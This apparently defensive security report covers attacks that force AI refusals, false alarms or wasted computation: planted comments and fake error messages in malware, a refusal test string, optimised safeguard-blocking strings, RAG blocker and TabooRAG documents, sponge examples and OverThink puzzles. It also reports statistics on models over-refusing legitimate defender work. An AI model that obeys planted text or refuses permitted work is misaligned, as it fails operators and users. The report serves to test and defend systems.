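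In the same experiments, Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 each refused in all three attempts when the file contained readable functions that really behaved like malware. When the researchers disguised the code, the refusals stopped and Opus decoded all of it. Operators of AI malware scanners should therefore expect ordinary malicious files to cause some refusals, even when no one was trying to cause them.

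*Acoda* (2026), which looked for ways to stop language models from analysing code, tested the idea on two small code models, DS-Coder-6.7B and CodeLlama-7B. The researchers added an example of a security flaw and a direct request not to analyse the code to each of ten code samples, then gave each sample to each model three times. Both models refused in some of their 30 runs, but fewer than half. Because the added text combined alarming content with an instruction, the experiment does not show which caused the refusals.

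### Fake errors and a request for a nuclear weapon

Later in June, SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) described Mac malware that steals data and gives its operator remote control. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, attributes the malware with high confidence to a group of operations aligned with North Korea. It contains 38 fake system messages that report expired access tokens, a lack of memory, a full disk and repeated failures. The messages also imitate the markers that analysis software puts around a file before giving it to a model, so the model might mistake the messages for notices from that software.

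SentinelLABS concludes that the malware's authors wanted an AI agent to abort, cut short or refuse its analysis. The messages can work without triggering a safeguard classifier. If a model treats them as real, it may end with a short, polite report that the session has failed, possibly without a refusal code. A scanning program that checks only for refusal codes would then miss the failed analysis.

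On 10 September, ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) reported a much simpler attempt. ESET, a Slovak security company, uses the name GuardBreaker for a comment containing a request for help building a nuclear weapon. Its researchers found the comment in a script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned hacking group, had used against a target in Ukraine. The script was meant to download MATCHBOIL, a program that only this group uses to install further malware. Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* adds that the group typically targets the transport and energy sectors.

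ESET takes the comment as a sign that the group expected some of its targets to use AI in their defences. This is plausible, because UAC-0099 had also written malware that checks whether common analysis tools are running. But adding a comment takes almost no effort, so an attacker might include one without knowing whether the target uses an AI scanner. The spread of these comments is therefore weak evidence of how well they work.

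### No named scanner defeated

None of these reports names a malware scanner that passed a file because its model refused. Endor Labs, Socket, SentinelLABS and ESET infer the text's purpose from its content and position. JFrog shows that the text can make widely used models refuse, but its researchers tested the models directly rather than a commercial scanner built on them.

Some later summaries reported what the attackers intended as if it had happened. OECD's *North Korea-Linked Gaslight Malware Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Analysis* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, states that the fake messages cause AI tools to misread or abort their analysis, which enables data theft. SentinelLABS had examined the program's code but did not report testing the messages on any AI tool.

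Most of the evidence comes from security companies that describe their own discoveries and sell products that compete with or supplement AI scanners. ESET's head of artificial intelligence, Juraj Janosik, told Help Net Security that AI analysis needs several other layers of detection behind it. This advice is sensible, though ESET sells such layers. Other researchers can examine the same files, so the technical details are easier to trust than the companies' judgement of how serious the threat is.

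The lack of a named victim is only weak evidence that the trick fails. A company whose scanner treats refusals as clean results may have no record of the refusals, and the researchers writing these reports see only the malware that somebody caught.

### Anthropic's refusal test string

For a time, a special string of characters was a far more reliable way to make Claude refuse. Anthropic published it in its developer documentation so that programmers could test how their software handled refusals without having to write a request that broke the company's rules and hope that it triggered the safeguard. *The Refusal String Attack* (clawtom, 2026) compares the string to the EICAR file, a harmless file that antivirus programs flag by design so that users can check that the software works.

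The safeguard reacted to the string even when it came from outside data. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, lists places where an attacker could put it, including support tickets, log files, wiki pages and chats with several participants. A language model does not retain earlier requests, so a chat program normally resends the whole stored conversation with each new message. If one message contains the string, every later request contains it too, and Claude refuses each one until somebody deletes that message or starts a new conversation.

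People outside the company found several uses for it:

- The blogger Aphyr added the string to every page of his website in the hope of reducing the amount of AI-written spam he received. In his tests, Claude stopped when it read such a page, but only if the string was in text formatted as code. Claude also often read a stored copy of a page, so he expected the change to take a few days to have its full effect.
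- Someone left the string on the Wikipedia talk page of an automated agent. According to clawtom, the agent's session ended every time its scheduled program fetched the page. Anyone with a Wikipedia account could have done this.
- SentinelLABS notes that leaked Shai-Hulud code also carried the string, apparently to stop Claude Code from analysing it.

Frichette points out that a system using Claude to enforce rules faced a further risk, because a user could plant the string in their own session to stop an automated compliance check from running. Olejnik, in *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches*, gives the example of an AI assessor that decides which checks to run on a document. If the document contains the string, the run ends before any check starts, and the record may look like that of a completed assessment. He recommends labelling such a document "assessment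 incomplete" and sending it through another process.

Frichette reports that Anthropic changed this behaviour in May 2026 and that the string no longer causes the refusal. The current version of Anthropic's guide does not mention it. The change removed one reliable trigger, but JFrog got Claude to refuse in June with an ordinary passage about weapons. Operators could also filter out the string before it reached the model, because it never varied. No equivalent filter exists for forbidden topics, because an attacker can describe them in endless ways.

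Harmless text can trigger the same safeguards. In *Exploiting Thoughtcrime in LLMs*, Dan Q (2026) reports that a safeguard flagged his request when he asked Claude to summarise an article about the weapons comments. He wondered whether writers could use the trick to keep AI systems away from their work. If they do, more harmless files will make scanners refuse, and a refusal will be weaker evidence that a file is malicious.

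### Cautious safeguards or careless pipelines

Some researchers blame the safeguards for being too cautious. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examines 2,390 requests to language models from a US competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request came from a defender. Requests with words such as "exploit" or "payload" met with refusals 2.72 times as often as neutral requests with the same meaning. Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, gives the refusal rates for different kinds of work:

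| Task | Share of requests refused |
|---|---|
| Strengthening a system's defences | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |
| All requests | 12.2% |

The refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7% when the researchers removed statements of purpose such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side) from requests. Campbell argues that attackers face no comparable restriction, so the safeguards amount to a denial of service against defenders. The study shows that the safeguards hinder defenders, but it did not measure how many attackers they stopped, so it does not show whether weaker safeguards would be better overall.

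Anthropic acknowledges part of this problem in its documentation, which warns that harmless cybersecurity work can trigger a refusal. Its help pages say that the system will often switch people who use Claude Fable 5 or 5.1 for routine security tasks to an Opus model (Anthropic). The company accepts this because the safeguards are meant to block access to its models' most powerful hacking abilities.

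On the opposing view, a refusal does harm only if a program treats it as a pass. Cohen calls a refusal a "null result" and recommends sending the file to other software, a sandbox (an isolated computer where it can run safely) or a person. *A JavaScript Comment That Made AI Security Scanners Give Up on Analysis* recommends treating a refusal as a high-priority warning. According to the commentary, programmes in which OpenAI and Anthropic relax restrictions for verified security professionals are also unlikely to solve the problem, because they establish who is using the model, but a comment in a malicious file could still stop the analysis.

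The invented registry shows how much depends on the fallback. Suppose that all 20 of its daily malicious packages carry a comment that makes the scanner refuse half the time:

- If the registry publishes refused packages, it lets through all 10 that the scanner refused and the usual 5% of the other 10, or 10.5 a day instead of 1.
- If it sends refused packages to a second check that misses 20% of malware, it lets through 2 of those 10, for a total of 2.5 a day.
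- If the second check misses less than 5%, the comment makes the malware more likely to be caught than an ordinary upload.

When malware gets past an automated scanner, the pipeline is mostly at fault. But safeguards still matter because the second check may be worse than the one it replaces. Companies use language models partly because they can interpret disguised code that fixed rules handle badly. For example, none of the static scanning engines on VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus products, detected the Gaslight sample when SentinelLABS wrote its report. A better pipeline also does nothing for a person who asks a model for help during an attack and gets a refusal.

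Two common precautions may reduce the number of refusals. One is to tell the model that the file is material to analyse, but a safeguard may still react to the text, and Campbell's results suggest that explanations can backfire. The other is to have the model examine comments and code separately, so that it still examines the code if the comments cause a refusal. Attackers can respond by moving the text into the code itself, for example into a message that the program never displays, so neither precaution removes the need to handle refusals properly.

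### Running the test

The test should establish whether every refusal leaves a record and sends the item to another check. Most of it can be done without any forbidden text. Developers can temporarily replace the model with a small program that returns prepared responses, which serves the same purpose as Anthropic's old test string. They should try each of these:

- a refusal code with no text
- a refusal code after half an analysis
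- a polite refusal in ordinary prose
- a report that the session has failed
- a validation error
- no response before the time limit

After each response, the item should still be on hold, the log should contain the item, the model, the type of refusal and the time, and a second check should have produced its own verdict. Refusals in prose are the hardest to recognise because their wording varies, so it is safer to make the model answer in a fixed format and treat anything other than a valid "pass" or "flag" as a refusal.

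The next stage uses the real model through the same interface as the live scanner. Testers need a harmless package that the second check is designed to flag, like the EICAR file, containing added text that the model's safeguards are known to reject. They should try the text at the beginning and end of a file and in the documentation. They should also put one such package in a batch of ordinary ones and check that the others still receive separate verdicts.

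The fallback can include sending the request to another model. Anthropic's service can do this automatically, and it records which model declined and which one answered. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Fallbacks*, the institute's evaluation software reports a safeguard's refusal as a distinct reason for stopping and records which model produced each answer. *Fallbacks* also lists limits on the automatic retry, which does not work in batch mode or on several other cloud services.

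An attacker may also be able to defeat the retry. The second model may refuse the same text. According to Anthropic, the service returns the original refusal if the second model is overloaded or has reached its usage limit, so someone who submits enough of these files might make the fallback unavailable. After a successful retry, the service can keep a conversation on the second model for about an hour, so a scanner that examines many files in one conversation could use a weaker model for the later ones. Each file should have its own conversation, and the last check should not depend on a language model. If a human reviewer does that check, the registry has to budget for the extra hours.

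Once the scanner is in use, a daily count can catch refusals that did not come up in testing. The registry's passes, flags, refusals and time-outs should add up to its 10,000 uploads, and every refusal and time-out should have a verdict from the second check. Even one missing verdict needs an explanation, because an attacker who finds the same gap can use it for every upload.

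## Testing whether attackers can block legitimate users

Forced refusals can hide an attacker's own file from a scanner, but attackers can also use refusals and false alarms against other people. The victim sends a harmless request, and something the attacker has added makes the system block it. The attacker usually can't see or change what the victim writes, so the added material has to work alongside text the attacker doesn't know in advance.

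### Making a safeguard reject harmless requests

Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025), in *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested this on safeguard classifiers for chatbots. In the test, a user types a request into a program on their own computer. The program adds the request to a template, which is fixed text such as a standing instruction about the style of the answer, and sends the result to a server, where a safeguard passes or blocks it. The attacker alters the template.

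Let f be the safeguard, with f = 1 if it blocks a text and f = 0 if it passes it. Let u be a user's request, t the original template and t′ the altered one. The attacker wants a single t′ such that, for every harmless request u,

f(u + t) = 0 and f(u + t′) = 1,

where the plus sign means joining two pieces of text. The small-change definition of an adversarial example concerns one known input, whereas here the same altered template has to work for every request.

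The researchers search for a string to add to the template. They start from an openly harmful request, which already makes the safeguard block most of the harmless requests it accompanies, and then change it step by step. In the white-box version, each round produces candidates by replacing some tokens and deleting others. The program discards any candidate that fails to block more than 60% of a small training set of harmless requests, and keeps the one with the lowest value of

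loss = C + 0.0001 × L² + 0.1 × S.

C is small when the safeguard is likely to answer "unsafe", L is the string's length in characters, and S measures how similar the string's meaning is to that of the harmful request it came from. The last two terms make the string harder for a person to notice. In one comparison, the existing search method that the researchers built on produced strings with an average length of 179 characters, and their own version produced strings with an average length of 40. A string of 179 characters has a length penalty of 3.2, and one of 40 characters has a penalty of 0.16.

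The harmless requests came from public collections of general questions, programming tasks, and problems in mathematics, logic and reading comprehension. The researchers kept some requests aside for testing and ran each experiment 20 times. These are the results for Llama Guard 3, a safeguard model that anyone can download:

| Tokens allowed in the string | Position in the request | Harmless requests blocked | Average length (characters) |
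|---|---|---|---|
| Any | End | 98.8% | 40 |
| Any | Start | 94.4% | 34 |
| Any | Random | 83.5% | 37 |
| English words only | End | 97.4% | 30 |
| English words without a list of toxic ones | End | 97.6% | 49 |
| English words without a list of toxic ones | Random | 81.8% | 57 |

The attack worked better on newer versions of Llama Guard. With the string in a random position, it blocked 53.5% of requests on the original version, 79.6% on the second and 83.5% on the third. It also worked better on short requests than on long ones, probably because the string makes up a larger share of a short text.

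Success rates for black-box attacks varied much more. On Llama Guard 3, adding a string of about 12 characters to the end of each request blocked 85.1% of requests. The same method blocked 52.7% on GPT-3.5 and 15.5% on GPT-4o, two of OpenAI's chat models. The search still used some information from the white-box attack, because it drew replacement words from a list of words that had come up often there. Strings built for Llama Guard 3 blocked 65.8% of requests on Llama Guard 2, but only 0.7% on GPT-4o. GPT-4o may resist the attack because it reasons better, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, but the comparison does not isolate the cause, since GPT-4o is a general chat model and Llama Guard is a dedicated classifier.

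The researchers also tried two defences that others had developed against jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model produce forbidden content. One makes random changes to each request to try to disrupt the attacker's string, and the other adds text optimised to counteract that string. The defences reduced the attack success rate to around 40%, but with some of them the safeguard performed poorly even when no attack was under way, catching fewer than 30% of harmful requests and blocking more than 10% of harmless ones. At those rates, the scanner at the invented package registry would miss at least 14 of the 20 malicious uploads a day and raise about 1,000 false alarms, which would take 166 hours to review.

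### What the attack adds

An attacker who can rewrite a template already has considerable power over the victim. Zhang and colleagues suggest several ways to get this access, including a flaw in the user's software. Their case study is AnythingLLM, a program for building chat applications. A public database listed 46 vulnerabilities for it, most of them involving improper access to files. Someone who can change a program's settings file may also be able to make it crash, redirect its requests or copy what the user types, all of which seem worse than a run of refusals.

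The attacker doesn't need an optimised string to cause the refusals. The search begins with a plain harmful request that already works on most inputs, and the optimisation mainly makes the string shorter and harder to recognise. This disguise helps the attacker somewhat, because a user who gets refusals may blame the chatbot's provider, whereas a crash would make them look at their own computer. The provider sees a customer who seems to keep sending forbidden requests. But the researchers acknowledge that anyone who inspects the template can remove the threat, and a user whose every request fails has a good reason to inspect it.

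The attack is more worrying if the attacker can get text into other people's requests without breaking into anything. In one of the researchers' scenarios, a website offers ready-made templates, some of which contain the attack text. In another, an AI agent adds to its prompt the contents of a file that the attacker controls. People may read a template before they adopt it, so a short, obscure string is useful in the first scenario. If nobody reads the file in the second, an ordinary paragraph about weapons might work just as well, as JFrog's experiment with the Shai-Hulud file suggests.

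The registry has the same weakness because many open-source projects accept contributions from strangers. A saboteur could offer a rival project a test file that contains alarming text, without uploading anything to the registry. If the maintainers accept the file, the scanner may flag or refuse their next release. A description of the system should therefore record who can add text to someone else's item, because the 97% figure is relevant only to those people.

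### Blocker documents

Some systems add outside text to users' requests by design. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers questions with the help of a collection of documents:

1. An embedding model turns every document into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. When a user asks a question, the system converts the question in the same way and picks out the documents whose numbers match it best, often five of them.
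3. The system puts those documents and the question into one prompt, and the language model writes an answer.

Anyone who can add a document to the collection can therefore put text in front of the model whenever somebody asks a matching question. In *Machine Against the RAG*, Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) used such a document, which they call a "blocker document", to make a system refuse one chosen question. A business owner might want to keep bad reviews out of AI-written summaries, or someone with a criminal record might want to suppress answers that mention it. A refusal can serve these people better than a false answer, because it makes no claim to check and users are accustomed to models declining to answer.

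A blocker document opens with a copy of the target question, so that the system will retrieve it. This worked for over 97% of the documents, and the system never retrieved one for a different question. The rest of the document is a string of 50 tokens, which the attacker finds by trial and error, starting with a row of exclamation marks. In each round, the attacker picks one position at random, tries 32 replacement tokens there, asks the system the question with each version in place, and keeps the version whose answer is closest to a chosen refusal. The researchers used three such refusals, based on a lack of information, harmful content or misleading content.

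The researchers tested 100 questions from each of two public datasets, one based on Wikipedia and one on web pages, and counted an attack as successful only if the system had answered the question before the attack. The middle column below covers both datasets. The last column gives results for documents built against one of the other five models and covers only the Wikipedia questions.

| Model in the attacked system | Success of documents built against it | Success of documents built against another model |
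|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 58–72% | 1–16% |
| Llama-2-13B | 51–60% | 0–9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44–73% | 13–19% |
| Vicuna-7B | 41–54% | 0–8% |
| Vicuna-13B | 31–50% | 2–12% |
| Mistral-7B | 28–45% | 0–8% |

The low figures in the last column mean that the attacker needs access to the real target. The search took 160 rounds on average, with 32 versions per round, so blocking a single question took more than 5,000 queries. Before each query, the attacker also has to edit the document and wait for the system to take in the change. A limit on queries, or a collection that updates once a day, would make this very slow. Documents built against the small models blocked at most 13% of questions on larger and commercial models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the researchers ran the search directly against GPT-4o, they blocked one question out of ten.

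A much simpler document, which tells the model to ignore everything else and refuse, blocked up to 90% of questions on some of the small models. This is ordinary prompt injection, and *Machine Against the RAG* tested two defences that retrain a model to disregard instructions inside data. SecAlign cut the success rate to 10% or less for the simple document and 20% or less for the optimised one. StruQ reduced the simple document's success rate in most cases, but the optimised document succeeded more often against models trained with StruQ than against undefended ones in eight of nine comparisons, each of which used only 20 questions.

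Shafran and colleagues also argue that safer models are easier to block. Of the models they compared, Llama-2-7B had the best overall score on DecodingTrust, a trustworthiness benchmark, and was the most vulnerable to blocker documents. A model trained to refuse more readily is plausibly easier to push into refusing. But the comparison covered only three models, and rankings from other safety benchmarks did not match resistance to blocking. A more cautious conclusion is that operators cannot infer from a good safety score how easily someone can block the system.

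Several cheaper defences worked against the optimised documents:

- The optimised part is gibberish, so a filter can look for unnatural text. The usual measure is perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text hard to predict. It averaged 291 for blocker documents and 16 for ordinary ones.
- If users phrased the question differently, the success rate fell to between 2% and 16%. A system can reword every question automatically, but between 5% and 14% of the reworded questions then lost an answer that they would have had without any attack. Others gained one.
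- Retrieving ten documents instead of three reduced the success rate from 72% to 26% on Vicuna-7B, but only from 60% to 51% on Llama-2-7B.

### A plausible reason to refuse

*When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes TabooRAG, a later attack that avoids both the gibberish and the thousands of queries. It uses readable documents that give the model a reason to refuse. In one example, a user asks the system to identify someone, and the planted document looks like a record of a court order protecting that person's identity. The document contains no instructions. The model refuses because it applies its own rules to the false information in the document.

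One language model writes the document, and the attacker tests it on a stand-in system with a different model, so the attacker does not need to query the real target. If the document ranks too low in the search results or the stand-in still answers the question, the first model writes another version. A growing list of approaches that worked on earlier questions speeds this up. Each document takes about nine language model calls on average, compared with 3,913 for Shafran and colleagues' blocker documents in the same experiments.

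A document built to make one model refuse can also work on others because developers train their models to refuse similar things, such as requests that involve physical harm, prejudice or breaking the law. Li and colleagues call this "alignment homogeneity". A string of gibberish exploits the quirks of one model, but a convincing legal reason may trigger a refusal in any model trained to refuse on legal grounds. Documents built against one model blocked between 42% and 85% of the Wikipedia questions on the others. Those built against Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, blocked 83% on GPT-5.2.

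The main experiments covered nine models and 200 questions from each of three datasets, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the stand-in throughout. When the researchers ran new documents through Prompt-Guard, a filter that looks for prompt injection, TabooRAG blocked 62% of questions on average, compared with an average of 37% for the best rival attack in each setting. Without the filter, a rival attack did better than TabooRAG in 10 of the 27 settings.

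GPT-5.2 was among the most vulnerable models. The table shows the share of questions that TabooRAG blocked on it with each defence in turn:

| Defence | Wikipedia questions | Web search questions | Questions that need several documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 69% | 95% |
| Rewording the question | 74% | 44% | 95% |
| Prompt-Guard on every retrieved passage | 77% | 71% | 83% |
| Removing passages that do not fit the question | 71% | 67% | 79% |
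| Second check on each refusal | 76% | 66% | 94% |
| Plausibility check on new documents | 75% | 65% | 92% |
| Fake-news detector on new documents | 54% | 67% | 77% |

Perplexity had exposed the earlier blocker documents, but it was about the same for these documents as for ordinary ones. A second check on each refusal hardly helped, because the planted document contains a plausible reason to refuse. Some defences made the problem slightly worse, because a filter that removes harmless passages but keeps the planted one leaves the model with less useful material for its answer.

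The exact percentages warrant caution. The researchers counted an attack as successful whenever the model declined or said it was unable to answer, so some successes may reflect confusion about conflicting documents rather than safety training. GPT-5.2 wrote the documents, judged the answers and was one of the targets, although people checked its judgements. The tests also used copies of public datasets. On a live site, a moderator might delete a fabricated court record, or its subject might complain.

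Even so, this attacker needs far less than the one who alters a template, only the ability to publish a page where the system will find it. The attacker needs a separate document for each question, which limits the attack to people who care about particular answers, but those are the people with a motive. The most direct defence is to control whose documents the system may use. An operator could also rerun a refused question several times, leaving out a different retrieved document each time. If the refusal disappears when a particular document is left out, a person should look at that document.

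### Traffic cones and driverless taxis

Ordinary objects can block a machine in the same way. In July 2023, California's Public Utilities Commission was about to decide whether Waymo and Cruise could expand their driverless taxi services in San Francisco. In response, a group called Safe Street Rebel placed traffic cones on the bonnets of empty taxis, a protest that became known as the "Week of Cone" (Fortune, 2023). According to NPR's *Armed with traffic cones, protesters are immobilizing driverless cars*, a car with a cone on its bonnet flashed its side lights and stayed where it was. A reporter from Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, watched the group stop one car from each company within 45 minutes.

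The protesters did not need to know anything about the cars' software. Reports differ on why the cars stopped. Electrek's *How an orange cone has become the symbol of opposition* (2023) describes the cones as covering the sensors, while Cuthbertson, in *Man accused of 'trapping' Waymos and pelting them with eggs*, writes that the software treats a cone as a construction hazard that it must not pass. In either case, stopping is sensible when the car cannot interpret something, since driving on would be more dangerous. The system fails closed, presumably by design, and the protesters exploited that.

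The damage depended mostly on how long a car took to recover. A human driver would have removed the cone. KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis* reported that the cars stayed stuck until a technician reset them, and the activists told Mission Local that company staff could arrive in as little as 10 minutes. Until then, other traffic had to get past the stopped car. The companies did not publish the number of incidents, though by late August Cruise had told Electrek that it had fallen considerably.

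Later cases had more serious consequences for passengers. Futurism's *Horrifying Video Shows Fedora-Wearing Creep Trapping Woman in Robotaxi to Harass Her* describes how two men in San Francisco stood in front of a Waymo car in 2024 and demanded the phone number of the woman inside. The car could not drive off, and she was stuck for several minutes. Waymo called such incidents "exceedingly rare" among its 100,000 trips a week. The car had correctly detected a person in its path, so a more accurate detector would not have helped her.

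In Denver, Waymo linked one man to at least 30 attacks on its cars after it began service there in September 2026. He blocked the taxis with his own car, surrounded them with cones and threw eggs at them. Attack of the Fanboy's *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times* puts the cost at about $2,000 so far, but Cuthbertson gives $800 to $2,000 per vehicle. The district attorney's office declined to bring criminal charges. Waymo has over 100 cars in the city, so one person with cones could not shut down the service, but he could keep taking cars out of it while spending almost nothing.

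The cars can also stop in large numbers without an attack. During a power cut on 20 December 2025, Waymo cars stalled at intersections across San Francisco and the company paused its service, according to The Independent's *Lyft and Uber drivers protest Waymo robotaxis as California considers further regulations*. An operator would need to count attacks and other stoppages separately to record events like this and still tell whether attacks were getting worse.

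### The false alarm rate under attack

Operators should measure the false alarm rate under attack, which is the share of harmless items that the system blocks when an attacker's material is present. For a system that answers questions, refusing a harmless question counts as a false alarm. Operators should report this rate next to the ordinary rate, measured on the same items without the attacker's material.

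Published attack success rates give only part of this picture. The researchers behind all three text attacks used only harmless requests that the system had passed or answered without an attack, which is a fair way to measure the attack but leaves out users whom the system was already failing. If a is the ordinary rate, s the attack success rate on the remaining items and r the rate under attack, then

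r = a + (1 − a) × s,

provided that items blocked before the attack stay blocked. For example, a RAG system that refuses 20% of harmless questions on an ordinary day and loses 76% of the rest to an attack would refuse 81% in total. Someone who saw only the 81% would blame the attacker for too much of it, and someone who saw only the 76% would not learn that a fifth of users were getting no answer anyway.

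Testers should put the attacker's material everywhere the system description shows that outsiders can add text. They should include a plain forbidden passage as well as optimised strings and plausible fake documents. They should also try different positions and repeat each trial, since a language model may answer the same prompt differently each time. If none of 200 harmless items is newly blocked, the true rate of new blocks for that attack is probably below about 1.5%.

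The harm also depends on the share q of items that the attacker can reach. The overall false alarm rate is (1 − q) × a + q × r. Suppose a saboteur can get text into 2% of the registry's harmless uploads, about 200 a day, and the scanner flags half of those. The other 9,780 uploads produce their usual 98 false alarms and the targeted ones produce 100, so the total roughly doubles. With the 19 malicious packages that the scanner catches, the reviewers now have about 36 hours of work a day instead of 20. Three reviewers working eight hours each would fall another 12 hours behind every day.

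An overall refusal rate can also hide a successful attack. If a company's question-answering system receives 100,000 questions a day and an attacker blocks one that 20 people ask, the refusal rate rises by 0.02 percentage points. That is too little for anyone to notice, even though the attack has fully succeeded. The log should therefore let operators count refusals by question, user and retrieved document, and an alert should go off when a question that the system used to answer starts to fail.

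The same report should include the miss rate, measured with the same settings, because an operator can always reduce false alarms by letting more through. It should also include the time it takes to release a harmless item after the system has blocked it. A reviewer who clears a package within ten minutes limits the damage even if the false alarm rate under attack is high, but a day's backlog may delay an urgent security fix for everyone who uses the package.

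## Testing for inputs that exhaust computing time

An attacker can delay legitimate users without causing any refusals or false alarms, by sending inputs that take far longer than usual to process. Operators usually buy enough computing capacity for the average request plus some margin. If inputs of the same size can need very different amounts of computation, an attacker can use up that margin with a few inputs that need much more than average.

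### Why some inputs cost more

A language model produces its answer one token at a time, and each new token requires another pass through the network, so long answers take more computing time than short ones. Spelling also affects computing time because it changes the number of tokens in the input. In *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) give the example of "Athazagoraphobia", which a typical program splits into 4 tokens. With one letter wrong it becomes 7 tokens, and a string of letters and slashes of the same length becomes 16.

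Some image classifiers save time with early exits, which are small classifiers attached at several depths of the network. The computation stops at the first exit whose confidence is high enough. A typical photograph of a dog may need only the first few layers, while an unusual one goes through all of them.

Object detectors, which find and label objects in an image, often generate many candidate boxes and compare them in pairs to remove duplicates. With 100 boxes there are up to 4,950 pairs, and with 1,000 up to 499,500, so an image that produces many spurious boxes can slow this step considerably. The survey *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) lists object detectors among the targets of published attacks.

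Reasoning models generate intermediate text, often hidden from the user, before they answer. The amount varies a lot even without an attack. According to *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a sum as simple as 2 + 3 can set off long and repetitive reasoning.

### Sponge examples

Shumailov and colleagues carried out the first systematic study of inputs designed to waste energy and time, which they named sponge examples. To find them, they used a genetic algorithm, a search that imitates breeding:

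1. The program starts with a pool of random texts, all of the same length.
2. It runs the model on each text and records the cost.
3. It keeps the most expensive 10%.
4. It joins the left part of one surviving text to the right part of another, changes some words at random, and returns to step 2 with the new pool.

In the white-box version, the cost was an estimate of the number of operations inside the network. The black-box version needed only a measurement of time or energy. The table compares the results of the white-box search with ordinary text of the same length, on a graphics processor:

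| Task | Energy, random text | Energy, sponge example | Time, sponge example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | 1.9× | 2.1× | 1.3× |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 13.5× | 26.6× | 20.6× |
| English to French | 2.7× | 4.3× | 3.9× |
| English to German | 1.4× | 30.8× | 26.5× |
| English to Russian | 2.8× | 26.4× | 22.9× |

The translation models were vulnerable mainly because the attack could make them produce very long outputs. On the pronoun task, random characters alone multiplied energy use by 13.5, so an attacker would hardly need to search for effective inputs.

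The researchers also attacked Microsoft's Azure translation service, which they could only query. Inputs of 50 characters raised the response time from 1 millisecond to as much as 6 seconds, and some translations ran to thousands of characters. The 6,000-fold increase reflects a very low baseline, so the six-second delay is the more useful figure. The experiments took about 200,000 queries. Azure sometimes responded quickly when the researchers resent texts that had been slow, probably because it had stored the answers.

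An attacker who can't measure the target does much worse. Sponge examples built for one translation model raised the resource use of others to 1.6 to 3.3 times the normal level, compared with 26 to 43 times for the original. Image classifiers were almost unaffected. Their energy use on a simulated chip rose by 1–3%, because they resize every picture to the same dimensions and do nearly the same work on each.

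### Slowing early-exit networks

Early exits remove some of that protection. *A Panda?* (Hong, Kaya and colleagues, 2020) measured how much an attacker can reduce the computation that early exits save. Its efficacy score is 0 if every image goes through the whole network and close to 1 if nearly all stop near the start.

Ordinary adversarial examples did not slow the networks much and often made them faster, because a confident wrong answer also triggers an early exit. Hong and colleagues changed each image so that every exit gave all the labels nearly equal probability, which left no exit confident enough to stop the computation. With changes of at most 0.03 per pixel, efficacy on a standard set of small photographs fell from 0.77 to 0.01, from 0.83 to 0.01 and from 0.89 to 0.06 on three networks. The networks lost between 93% and 99% of the computation they had saved by exiting early.

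The attack usually reduced accuracy sharply as well. On the first network, accuracy fell from 88% to 13%, which an operator would soon notice. But a modified version of the attack kept accuracy at 81% and still reduced efficacy to 0.02.

The researchers also simulated a small device that handles easy images itself and sends the rest to a server. The attack raised the average delay from 0.5 to about 11 milliseconds on one dataset and from 7.4 to about 11 on another. The paper's headline figure of 1.5–5× is instead the victim's extra delay divided by the time the attacker spent computing each image.

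Training the network on attacked images helped only partly. Efficacy under attack rose from 0.01 to between 0.32 and 0.44, but accuracy on ordinary images fell from 89% to about 72%. A simpler protection is to have enough capacity to run the full network on every image. No image can require more than one complete pass, so an attacker can eliminate the savings in computation but can't overload the system. Text generation has no such limit unless the operator sets one.

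### Reasoning models

An attacker can make a model waste computing time on someone else's request. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) planted puzzles in documents that a reasoning model reads while answering a user's question. The planted text gives the model a plausible reason to work through the puzzle but keeps the solution out of the answer. The user sees a normal reply, and whoever runs the application pays for the hidden reasoning.

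The puzzles that used the most computing time had many small steps that the model could check, and they did not need to be hard for people. A Sudoku took about 21,000 reasoning tokens on average, while problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad took about 8,900.

Kumar and colleagues tested nine models with a general-purpose version of the attack. These are five of them, on 100 questions about short passages and 100 questions about facts:

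| Model | Reasoning tokens, passages | Accuracy, passages | Reasoning tokens, facts | Accuracy, facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 160 → 7,440 (46×) | 100% → 100% | 570 → 7,150 (13×) | 91% → 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 160 → 6,120 (39×) | 97% → 97% | 450 → 5,820 (13×) | 76% → 72% |
| GPT-5 | 150 → 2,940 (20×) | 100% → 99% | 560 → 3,610 (6×) | 84% → 80% |
| Claude 3.7 | 140 → 2,870 (20×) | 97% → 98% | 340 → 1,710 (5×) | 78% → 83% |
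| Mistral | 260 → 3,490 (13×) | 99% → 98% | 1,050 → 3,600 (3×) | 60% → 60% |

Answers mostly stayed correct on these questions, but less reliably on harder ones. On murder-mystery puzzles, Claude 3.7's accuracy fell from 80% to 66% and o3-mini's from 60% to 50%, though each figure is based on only about 50 puzzles.

The factor of 46 is large mainly because the easy questions needed so little reasoning. Under attack, o1 used between 7,150 and 7,710 tokens on every task, whether it normally used 160 or 1,300. If a scanner already spent 5,000 reasoning tokens on each package, an extra 7,000 would multiply its token use by only 2.4. Testers should therefore report the number of added tokens as well as the ratio.

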